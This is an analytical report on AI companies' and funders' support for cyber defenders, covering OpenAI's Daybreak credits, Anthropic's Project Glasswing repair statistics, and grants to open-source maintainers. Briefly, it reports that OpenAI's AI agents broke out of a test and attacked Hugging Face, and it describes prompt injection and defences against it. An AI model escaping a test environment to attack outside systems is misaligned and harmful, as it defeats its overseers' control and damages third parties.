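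The HACMS demonstration succeeded, but ordinary engineering teams couldn't adopt its techniques. Years later, DARPA is funding PROVERS to address this problem.

RACER gives an army a vehicle that can do something its old vehicles couldn't, whereas a verified or translated library does the same job as the one it replaces and benefits its users by preventing attacks. The library's buyer has to pay for the change, retrain staff and accept some risk of new faults, without getting any new functions.

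Some of TRACTOR's tests partly reduce that burden by requiring the Rust version of a library to work as a direct replacement for the C version, so a maintainer could replace one library at a time without changing the rest of the system. DARPA's contracts pay the teams that build the translator. A maintainer who adopts its output still has to learn Rust, review the new code and take responsibility when something breaks.

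## Company grants, credits and subsidized access for cyber defenders

AI companies often help cyber defenders by providing their own products free or at a discount. OpenAI's announced support has grown from a $1 million grant fund in 2023 to a $1 billion promise in September 2026. The company has published much less about how much of that support defenders have used.

### The first grants

OpenAI started its Cybersecurity Grant Program with $1 million, to be paid in increments of $10,000 as cash, API credits or an equivalent. API credits let a recipient's own software use OpenAI's models. The company preferred practical tools, rejected projects on attacking systems, and wanted grantees to share their results as widely as possible.

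By March 2025, OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program had reviewed more than 1,000 applications and funded 28 research projects, according to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). An equal split of the original $1 million would have given each project about $36,000, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the actual grant amounts or how much of the money was cash. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) names eight recipients.

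| Recipient | Work |
|---|---|
| David Wagner's laboratory, University of California, Berkeley | Stopping prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack an AI model |
| Coguard | Using AI to find badly configured software |
| Mithril Security | Running AI models so that even the provider's administrators can't see users' data |
| Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro | Training and free tools for students, journalists and investigators |
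| Adam Breuer's laboratory, Dartmouth | Stopping attackers from reconstructing a model's private training data |
| Boston University | Helping language models find and fix flaws in code |
| University of California, Santa Cruz | AI agents that respond to intruders in a network |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Automating decisions in security tests, and trying AI agents in hacking contests |

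Some of this work produced things other people could use. By June 2024 Mithril had put its code and a description of its design online, and Bernadett-Shapiro had created a workshop and a starter kit. Wagner's group later published StruQ and SecAlign, two ways of training a model to follow the developer's instructions and ignore any in the text it reads. University laboratories usually have several funders, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's support contributed to these methods. OpenAI's 2025 update mentions "critical insights" from the 28 projects but no organisation that regularly uses a tool from any of them.

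### From research to product access

In 2026 OpenAI put much more emphasis on getting defenders to use its models, and set aside $10 million in API credits through the grant programme, according to IT Digest's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber to Strengthen Global Defense Ecosystem*. The first recipients included Socket and Semgrep, which work on securing third-party software components, and the security research firms Calif and Trail of Bits, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. OpenAI's *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem* lists large banks and security companies that joined Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted organisations models with fewer restrictions on security work.

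According to *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (Coker, 2026), OpenAI launched Daybreak, its main programme for cyber defenders, in May and split it into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue uses OpenAI's ordinary models for common defensive jobs. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work, such as confirming that an attacker could exploit a flaw.

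The programme's best-documented results come from Patch the Planet, which helps open-source maintainers deal with flaws that AI tools find. OpenAI founded it with Trail of Bits and helps fund it, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Experts check the AI's findings and test the patches, and maintainers decide which to accept. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 65 projects under review, 1,885 findings, 661 patches and 458 patches accepted. The 69 percent acceptance rate suggests that most of the patches were useful. People who run the software still have to install the patched versions to benefit.

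According to the same page, OpenAI has committed $17 million in credits and direct support to open-source security. This may include some of the $10 million, since Calif and Trail of Bits appear in both, so adding the two sums could count some money twice. Dividing $17 million by the 458 patches wouldn't give the cost per patch, because the money also supports maintainers outside the 65 projects and OpenAI may not have spent it all.

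### The August open letter

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies and organisations called for a global surge in AI-powered cyber defence. *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the signatories, along with security firms such as CrowdStrike and payment companies such as Visa. A week later, OpenAI put the number of signatories at over 150.

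OpenAI's letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* argues that defenders have a short time to use AI to repair old weaknesses before attacks using similar AI become far more common. It asks every organisation to make security an immediate priority, and governments to pay for protecting essential services that lack staff or money. It also asks AI companies to provide access to their models, "significant funding", training and practical help. The letter gives no amounts and, as TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* points out, sets no deadlines.

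One of its better ideas is that security companies should measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether the repairs work. Those measures would also suit AI companies' programmes and be far more informative than the value of the credits. Several signatories sell security products and would profit from the spending they recommend. That doesn't make the warning wrong, but it is a reason to ask for such measures.

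### What the billion covers

OpenAI announced a $1 billion commitment to cyber defenders on 3 September. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) first says the sum covers training, technical support, partnerships and subsidized access to Daybreak's models and products. It later describes the whole $1 billion as subsidized access, which OpenAI wants defenders to use within six months, by early March 2027. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* calls it credit against OpenAI's own products. Without a breakdown, outsiders can't tell how much will pay for people to train, for example, a water company's staff. The commitment is the company's and is separate from the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion.

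The programme starts in the United States and gives priority to water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and other organisations with limited security resources. They can register their interest, but OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that this guarantees neither eligibility nor funding. The Drop Times' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* reports that OpenAI hasn't defined which independent open-source projects qualify. A volunteer who maintains a small library may therefore have to apply to learn whether it is eligible.

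Subsidized access can be free or discounted. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical help. In a separate agreement a week after the $1 billion promise, it offered Daybreak Blue at half price to US governments at every level until the end of 2028, but kept Daybreak Red at the standard price, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). The company says this agreement builds on the $1 billion but doesn't say whether the discounts count towards it. If they do, a city that pays $50,000 for $100,000 of use could add either amount to the total, depending on how OpenAI calculates it.

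### What had arrived by December

By early December, half of the six months had passed. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how much of the $1 billion defenders had used, or how many organisations had received any of it. Its figure of 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces is for Daybreak before the promise, and includes security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement.

The main American pilot is with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps state and local governments defend their networks. Its parent organisation, the Center for Internet Security (2026), plans to publish practical guidance and lessons from the work. The pilot lasts six months, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so it is too early to expect final results. Neither partner has said how many organisations are taking part. OpenAI also says that utilities serving more than half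 of the US population attended one of its meetings, but Help Net Security notes that this figure measures only attendance.

There is more evidence of use abroad. OpenAI announced access for Ukraine's government in September, and the BBC reported that it would be free, according to *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026). The European Union's cybersecurity agency used OpenAI's models to find software flaws across EU institutions, and OpenAI says all the flaws have been fixed. The result is useful, but the agency has its own security experts, and OpenAI doesn't say that the $1 billion paid for the work.

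NATO's use gives a sense of how much $1 billion could buy. It has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token. If a million tokens cost $5 on average, which is only an assumption, NATO's busiest month would be worth $1.5 million. About 110 organisations would have to use that much every month to use up $1 billion in six months, or about 37 if the average price were $15. Small water companies and community banks will probably use far less, so OpenAI will need a very large number of them, or some much bigger users, to meet its target.

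Cybersecurity Dive reports that in July, suspected Iran-linked attackers hit water and wastewater utilities in at least 12 states, in many cases locking operators out of their networks, and caused several temporary shutoffs. OpenAI says that teams using its support reviewed code and settings, developed patches and confirmed that the patches worked while the water systems kept running. It doesn't say how many utilities accepted the offer or how much of the $1 million they used.

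### What $1 million of credits is worth

A fair valuation of credits has to account for the gap between list price and running cost, any that go unused, and the staff time a recipient needs to act on the results.

Suppose a company gives a regional water utility $1 million of credits, and the utility uses 40 percent before they expire. Running the models costs the company 30 cents per dollar of usage at list price. The scans produce 600 possible flaws, and an engineer needs two hours to check each one. Of these, 150 matter, and each takes another 16 hours to fix, including testing and installation. The utility pays $75 an hour for the engineer's time. These figures are invented, but the 25 percent of findings that lead to a repair is close to the 24 percent that Patch the Planet has reached so far.

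| What is measured | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Credits announced | List price | $1,000,000 |
| Credits used | 40% of $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Company's cost | 30% of $400,000 | $120,000 |
| Utility's staff cost | (600 × 2 + 150 × 16) hours × $75 | $270,000 |

The company announces $1 million and spends $120,000. The utility spends more than twice as much as the company to benefit from the gift.

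The staff time is 3,600 hours, or about two years of work for one person. If the utility can spare only 900 hours, and its engineer checks and repairs the flaws in the order they appear, she will fix about 37 of the 150. Doubling the credits would only add more flaws to her list. Another $67,500 in cash would pay for 900 more hours and roughly 37 more repairs.

Better AI should reduce these hours, since Daybreak can already help develop and test fixes. But someone who knows the plant has to decide when to install them, because restarting a pump's controller at the wrong moment could interrupt the water supply. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) makes the same objection to the $1 billion programme, arguing that many operators need more workers who understand how to protect physical systems, and that access to a model doesn't supply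 them.

If the utility instead got the same use at a 50% discount, it would pay the company $200,000 for something that cost $120,000 to provide. The company would earn $80,000 while reporting a $200,000 subsidy. But a company short of computing power might have to turn away customers who would pay full price. Giving away the credits could then cost it as much as $400,000, the list price of what the utility used.

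At the example's rates, $1 billion of free credits would cost OpenAI about $120 million. The actual cost could be far higher or lower, because OpenAI hasn't published what it costs to provide the credits or what share recipients use. Until it does, the $1 billion is best treated as a commitment at list price and shouldn't be added to cash grants dollar for dollar.

### Google and Microsoft

Some of Google's programmes pay for people to do security work, which credits do not cover. In June 2023 it pledged $20 million through its charitable arm for cybersecurity clinics at American universities, where students help local organisations such as schools and small hospitals protect themselves. In February 2024 it announced $2 million for research on AI and security, with recipients including the University of Chicago, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. These sums are much smaller than OpenAI's $1 billion,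 but a student who spends a term fixing a hospital's settings provides the labour that the water utility in the example lacked.

Microsoft's offer to rural American hospitals in June 2024 was closer to OpenAI's approach. It included discounts of up to 75 percent on security products for smaller hospitals, as well as free security assessments and training. Some larger rural hospitals that already used Microsoft's products could get its most advanced security package free for a year. That could help a hospital a great deal, but after the year ended the hospital would have to pay for the package or change supplier.

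Both companies also support open-source security through the Alpha-Omega project, and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub has its own fund for maintainers. Anthropic gives selected defenders access to its models through Project Glasswing.

### A head start or a sales campaign

The companies' main argument for helping defenders now is that a flaw a utility repairs this year will be useless to an attacker who gets a powerful model next year. In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the company first released its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders for this reason. He adds that other companies have since released open-weight models, which anyone can download, with cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) also argues for reaching defenders before attackers use AI at scale.

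This is a good reason to act quickly, and it fits the six-month target. It is a weaker reason to give most of the help as credits, because a head start is little help to a utility that can't repair the flaws in time.

OpenAI also has a commercial motive. Recipients spend the credits on OpenAI's products, learn to use them and may start paying when the credits run out. OpenAI was also preparing to go public when it made the promise, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI commits $1B to AI cyberdefense program for frontline defenders*. A large number of new government users would presumably appeal to investors.

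Microsoft gave US federal agencies free security upgrades after a White House summit in 2021. Former employees told Renee Dudley, who reported on the upgrades for ProPublica in 2024, that the company expected agencies to keep them and pay after the trial, because switching to a competitor would be difficult and expensive. Microsoft said its only aim was to answer an urgent government request for better security. The upgrades might have protected the agencies and also been a very effective sales campaign.

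The risk of depending on one company varies with the work. Once a maintainer accepts a patch, it stays in the software after the credits expire, and people who have never used OpenAI's products benefit too. A utility that relies on Daybreak to watch its network every day has to keep paying, or find and learn another system. Free credits therefore suit a one-off search through old code much better than daily monitoring.

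Daybreak also lets OpenAI decide who counts as a trusted defender. Some vetting is reasonable for tools that could also help attackers, but this power fits awkwardly with d/acc, particularly with Buterin's fear of one trusted company dominating the world.

The hardest criticism for OpenAI to answer is that it helped create the risk it is offering to reduce. In July 2026 its AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TechInformed reports that an independent assessment found about 700 agents took part. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, the day before the open letter and eight days before the $1 billion promise.

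Brockman treats the attack as evidence that every company has hidden weaknesses and must fix them quickly. He is probably right, and many of those weaknesses would have existed without OpenAI. But a company whose agents have broken into someone else's systems has reasons beyond charity to pay for defence. Under the liability rules Buterin favours, it might owe some of that money to the victims as compensation, and they could spend it on engineers or a competitor's model. OpenAI could let recipients choose how to spend its support in the same way now.

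## Project Glasswing: from reported flaws to repaired software

Anthropic runs Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers with similar AI can exploit them. It has the fullest public record of the company programmes for cyber defenders, because Anthropic counts the suspected flaws its models find, the ones it reports and the ones maintainers repair. By 2 November 2026, the models had found 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had patched 629.

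### The money and the partners

The project began on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

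In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They came from more than 15 countries, and many worked in fields that the first group barely covered, such as power, water and health care (Davison, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, 2026). Each first had to meet security requirements, which is sensible because anyone who stole a partner's access could use the model to attack. By October, Anthropic had merged Glasswing with a scheme for vetted security professionals and created three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

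| Announced | Support | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Up to $100 million for partners | Usage credits | Committed |
| April 2026 | $2.5 million for the open-source security groups Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | Cash | Paid by August |
| April 2026 | $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation | Cash | Paid by August |
| August 2026 | $35 million for open-source security | Usage credits | Committed, starting with a few pilot grants |

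The split of the cash comes from *Introducing Project Glasswing* by Zemlin (2026), who heads the Linux Foundation. Cash is about 3 percent of the $139 million announced. The rest is credits at list price, which are hard to value for the same reasons as OpenAI's, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how much anyone has used.

Apple and JPMorganChase could easily have paid for the model themselves, but they couldn't buy access to it before the public had anything similar. That early access was probably worth more to them than the credits. A volunteer project, by contrast, may lack both the money for the model and the people to deal with the flaws it finds.

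Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, which consists entirely of Claude credits. The credits go to organisations that help maintainers, and are for patching flaws in widely used software, automating that work in ways other projects can copy, or redesigning software to resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic promised to name the first recipients within weeks. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) points out that credits help only projects that already have people to use them.

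### From a suspected flaw to an installed update

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a model finds, before anyone has checked it. One candidate was a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity and make a fake bank site look genuine.

One of six outside security firms then reproduces the flaw and judges how severe it is. If the flaw is real and no fix exists yet, the maintainer gets a detailed report and has to understand it, decide whether it describes a real danger, and write and release a patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first progress report, says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. It also says that details are usually published 90 days after discovery or, if a patch is ready before then, about 45 days after the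 patch.

The maintainers of wolfSSL have patched the certificate flaw, but a router or car that uses the software remains exposed until its manufacturer releases the new version and a user installs it.

Some maintainers ask for everything the models find, and Anthropic sends them reports that no outside firm has checked. The table includes both these and the checked reports. The counts come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026), except for the figure of 217, which VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) took from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings.

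| Step | Findings at 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported after a check | 1,862 |
| Reported without an outside check | 3,225 |
| All reports, to 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched by the maintainer | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 217 |
| Installed by users | Unknown |

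The firms have confirmed more than three times as many flaws as Anthropic has checked and reported to maintainers. Some of the confirmed flaws were already known, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the others. Maintainers have responded to 71 percent of the reports they received. Repairs are slow because the patches take a long time to write.

The backlog of unpatched flaws is growing. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Since then, Anthropic has reported 3,491 more and maintainers have patched 532 more, which is over six new reports for each new patch. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the remaining 4,458 flaws, although they will reasonably decline to fix some of them.

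### Four repair rates from the same data

There are four ways to calculate the repair rate, because there are two ways to count repairs and two totals to divide them by.

| Repairs counted | Share of 37,966 candidates | Share of 5,087 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 629 patched, from the dashboard | 1.7% | 12.4% |
| 217 marked as fixed, from the ledger | 0.6% | 4.3% |

All four rates are arithmetically correct. Dividing by candidate flaws shows how many suspected flaws the whole process has yet to repair, but it counts unreported flaws as maintainers' failures. Dividing by reported flaws is fairer to maintainers, but Anthropic could raise that rate by reporting fewer flaws.

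The choice between 629 and 217 matters more, and the public data partly explains the difference. The ledger lists 4,866 findings as "disclosed" and 217 as fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). These add up to 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's total for reports, so about 412 patched flaws are probably still listed as "disclosed". One likely reason is that Anthropic withholds a flaw's details until the disclosure window closes, which can be weeks after the patch.

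That makes 12.4 percent the best of the four figures for judging what happens to a report. The worst is 0.6 percent, because its numerator is an incomplete count of repairs and its denominator includes tens of thousands of unreported candidates. Even 12.4 percent is a poor rate. In May, Anthropic explained the small number of patches partly by saying that most reports were still within their 90 days, but that no longer applies to the earliest reports. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 percent of those flaws would still be unpatched more than five months later, apart from any that Anthropic has since removed from its count.

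### VulnCheck's criticism

VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity has followed Glasswing since April and calls the results "a staggering failure". VulnCheck sells data about software vulnerabilities, and Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that Garrity's November article ends by advertising the company's products. Cornelißen also runs an AI-assisted search for flaws, so both have a stake in the subject. Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when Poireault's article appeared, but its published definitions answer some of the criticism.

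Garrity claims that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but only 15 fixes. The 15 comes from the ledger, where the number of fixed flaws rose from 202 to 217. Meanwhile, the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Garrity had already complained in September that the two counts didn't match (Garrity 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). His own list of 442 public vulnerability records that credit Anthropic also suggests that 217 is too low, since projects usually publish such a record along with a fix.

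He also misreads the ledger's duplicate entries, which rose from two in September to more than 1,650 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as an entry that describes the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise doesn't prove, as VulnCheck claims, that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic delays. If someone outside had already reported the flaw, Anthropic marks the entry as withdrawn, and there were 419 withdrawn entries in November for this and other reasons. Anthropic found that it had reported many flaws more than once, so some overloaded maintainers were reading about flaws already on their list.

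The evidence for Garrity's point about delay is stronger. In September he counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck had already described a case in the encryption library OpenSSL, where the security company AISLE found a flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. If Anthropic holds a flaw for months, an attacker may also find it in the meantime.

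Garrity is also right about severity. Of the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Inflated ratings waste maintainers' time because they use the ratings to decide what to fix first.

By comparison, Cornelißen's own project reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, after checking each flaw and preparing a demonstration of it, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. The numbers are small and come from the person running the project, but they are consistent with the idea that a larger share of reports lead to repairs when the reports are fewer and better prepared.

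### What the 94.2 percent covers

The outside firms judged 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed to be real, which Anthropic reports as a "true positive rate" of 94.2 percent. This is good evidence that the models rarely invent flaws of the kind the firms examine. But the firms reviewed only 17 percent of the 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic gives priority to those that seem most serious. The share of real flaws among the other 31,590 could be higher or lower, so applying the 94.2 percent rate to all candidates would not give a reliable total.

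The rate also doesn't apply to most reports that maintainers receive, since 63 percent of those didn't go through the outside check. And it counts real flaws that the maintainer won't fix, perhaps because an attacker could never reach the faulty code, as well as flaws that somebody had already reported, even though finding those again makes nobody safer.

Anthropic acknowledges that a firm may be wrong and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact. The true positive rate has risen from 90.8 percent in May, but that doesn't necessarily mean the project is protecting more people.

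### The opt-in scanner and curl's 45 reports

On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically scans open-source projects and sends its models' reports to maintainers. By then Anthropic had over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Only projects that opt in receive the reports, and no person reviews them before they go out, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (2026).

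The service accepts established projects that matter for security. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service suits those that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This matters because the scanner removes the delay at the outside firms by giving their work to the maintainer. A project with spare engineers may welcome this, but a lone volunteer who is already behind on reports would be worse off.

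The best public test so far comes from curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet. One of its maintainers signed it up in late October, and on 5 November Anthropic sent 45 suspected vulnerabilities in a single email. Press coverage used an early count of 34 reports, of which curl had found 19 not to be vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, later gave the verdict on all 45 in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

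| Verdict | First 34 reports | All 45 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 6 | 5 |
| Not a vulnerability | 19 | 40 |
| Awaiting a decision | 9 | 0 |

Of the 40 cases that were not vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was completely wrong. The scanner's success rate was therefore 91 percent (41 of 45) if ordinary bugs count, but 11 percent (five of 45) if only vulnerabilities do. The curl team had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, so an older batch of similar quality might have scored higher.

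Even an ordinary bug takes time to repair. Stenberg writes that some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but that more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. By 18 November, 11 of the bugs were still pending, and nobody had yet analysed another 23 that Anthropic had listed separately as ordinary bugs. A maintainer who accepted the patch in the completely wrong report without reading it would have introduced into curl the vulnerability that the report described.

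An earlier batch had a similar result. According to Cornelißen, Stenberg said in May that hours of checking had reduced five "confirmed" findings from Mythos to one low-severity vulnerability.

In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) argues that AI-assisted reports are usually accurate, though too wordy, and that refusing to read them would betray curl's users. He thinks the 45 reports were of high quality, except that they tended to label everything a vulnerability. But he says curl may reconsider taking part if future scans find only such trivial problems.

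The scanner added work for maintainers who were already overloaded. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, blames an "avalanche" of reports from all sources and says every key maintainer feels overloaded. Attackers can read the public reports too, so curl still handles the most serious flaws in private. The policy is a reasonable response to a shortage of people, but a better-staffed project could have kept more reports private.

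### Repairs and attacks that the ledger can't show

The ledger covers flaws that Anthropic itself looked for in open-source software. It leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, which may be the larger part of Glasswing's benefit. Anthropic said that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by late May. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. There is no public count of repairs for most partners, but Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

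Companies that own their code can repair it much faster. In three weeks, business customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Security, a related Anthropic product that was then running on a less capable model. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. Anthropic says this is because the customers were fixing their own software and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Outsiders can't check the figure because the customers don't publish the flaws.

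Anthropic's ledger lets outsiders partly check its findings in open-source software. Each entry begins as a hash, a short code computed from the full description of the flaw. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is unchanged. This doesn't prove when Anthropic found the flaw, because the date comes from its own records. The ledger also doesn't show how many people have installed a patch.

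Records also can't show how many attacks the repairs prevented. Garrity found evidence of attackers using only two of the 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. One of the two lets a stranger read the database behind a website that runs on the publishing software Ghost. He takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that maintainers patched the flaws in time, or that attackers had easier ways in, and the number alone isn't evidence for one explanation over the others.

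When it announced a wider cyber defence programme in October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing's partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Anthropic's most concrete example of a prevented loss comes from a partner bank, where Mythos Preview helped to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. The ledger omits this case because the model caught a fraud rather than a flaw in open-source code.

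## Cash grants to the people who maintain open-source software

Since May, Anthropic has reported more than six flaws in open-source software for every one that maintainers have patched, and more scanning would only add to the backlog. Several funders instead give cash grants to maintainers and the organisations that employ them, to pay for working hours. In October 2026, an emergency in the programming language PHP tested what some of these grants had paid for.

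### Why repair takes people's time

An AI model can describe a suspected flaw in minutes, but someone who knows the program still has to check it and find a fix that doesn't break other software. PHP's security team is a small group of volunteers and paid contractors. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a member reads each report and tries to reproduce it before anyone gives a verdict. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

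Other projects have similar queues. The team behind the encryption library OpenSSL now gets roughly 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). If each took four hours to assess, assessment alone would have grown from about one week of work a month to nearly two full-time jobs. In May Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

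Grants for scanning code produce more reports of flaws. A salary can pay someone to fix those flaws and redesign risky code so that fewer appear in future. But few people know a large program well enough to repair its core, and a new recruit may need months to learn it. Grants therefore work fastest when they let people who already know the code work on it instead of their other jobs.

### Who pays, and on what terms

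| Scheme | Source of the money | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-Omega, with OpenSSF | Seven AI and technology companies | $12.5 million announced in March 2026 | Security posts and other work at open-source organisations |
| Sovereign Tech Agency | German government | €23 million in 2022–2024 | Specified work on about 60 projects |
| GitHub Secure Open Source Fund | Companies including Microsoft, Stripe and Shopify | $10,000 per project | Maintainers who take a three-week security course |
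| Common Good Cyber Fund | Five governments, Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Internet Society | $3.85 million over two years | 14 cybersecurity nonprofits |

The $12.5 million came from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). Anthropic announced its Glasswing donation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF three weeks later, so adding the two sums may count some money twice.

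Alpha-Omega often pays for security specialists at organisations that maintain programming languages. It lists $160,000 for the Python Software Foundation to continue one such post. The work included improving how Python's response team operates and planning software bills of materials, which list the components inside a program.

In May 2026, Alpha-Omega funded a six-month post at the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers. The foundation did not state the amount (PHP Foundation, 2026). It hired Volker Dusch to help projects written in PHP sort their reports and use AI security tools, and to plan for after the grant ends. Dusch also spent some of the money on scanning, so the grant paid for finding vulnerabilities as well as fixing them. In September the grant paid for a second person, Daniel Scherzer, to work through reports that weren't vulnerabilities but could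 still improve PHP (PHP Foundation, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, 2026).

Six months is an awkward length for a job like this. Dusch's employer gave him time off, which many wouldn't, and he had to plan for the end of the grant almost as soon as he arrived.

The Sovereign Tech Agency buys specified work under public procurement law, according to Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025). In its first two years of investment, it spent an average of about €380,000 per project. It spent €205,000 on PHP in 2023 and 2024 for a new extension installer, better documentation, a testing tool and a security audit. The installer reached version 1.0 in June 2025. The agency later paid for 530 hours of work on the code that PHP uses to handle files and network connections.

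Paying for specified work makes it easy to check what the money produced. It works less well for emergencies, because nobody can specify in advance which flaw a maintainer will urgently need to fix.

### What changed at Sniffnet

Sniffnet, a free program for monitoring a computer's network traffic, was one of 50 projects in the April 2026 session of GitHub's fund. If each project received $10,000, the session's grants totaled $500,000. Sniffnet's developer describes the results in Bellini (2026), *What I learned securing Sniffnet with the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund*.

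Bellini first produced an incident response plan, which sets out who does what after a break-in. He then produced a threat model, a list of the ways an attacker might harm each important part of the project. He sorted threats into six types, such as tampering and impersonation. A project with 20 important parts would need 120 entries to cover every combination, and someone would have to keep them up to date. Bellini advises starting with the parts where an attack would be most likely and do the most damage.

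He also used GitHub's security tools to close "a few gaps". Sniffnet already had the most important protections, an independent audit, and a developer with a master's degree in cybersecurity, so a typical project might gain more from the course. At $75 an hour, $10,000 pays for 133 hours, or a little over three weeks of full-time work. That is roughly the time a maintainer might spend on the course, so the grant leaves little for repairs afterwards.

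### The Common Good Cyber Fund

The Common Good Cyber Fund focuses least on maintainers. According to *Announcing the 2026 Common Good Cyber Fund Grantees* (Afonso, 2026), five of its 14 grants support essential security infrastructure, seven protect people and organisations under serious digital threat, and two improve coordination. Access Now, for example, will get $300,000 to strengthen local help desks for activists and journalists.

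On 2 December, the Internet Society Foundation announced $3.85 million in grants, averaging $275,000 each over two years. That gives a nonprofit much more time to plan than Dusch had, and the funded work has few paying customers. The awards are too recent to have produced results, and only part of the total can count as money for maintaining software.

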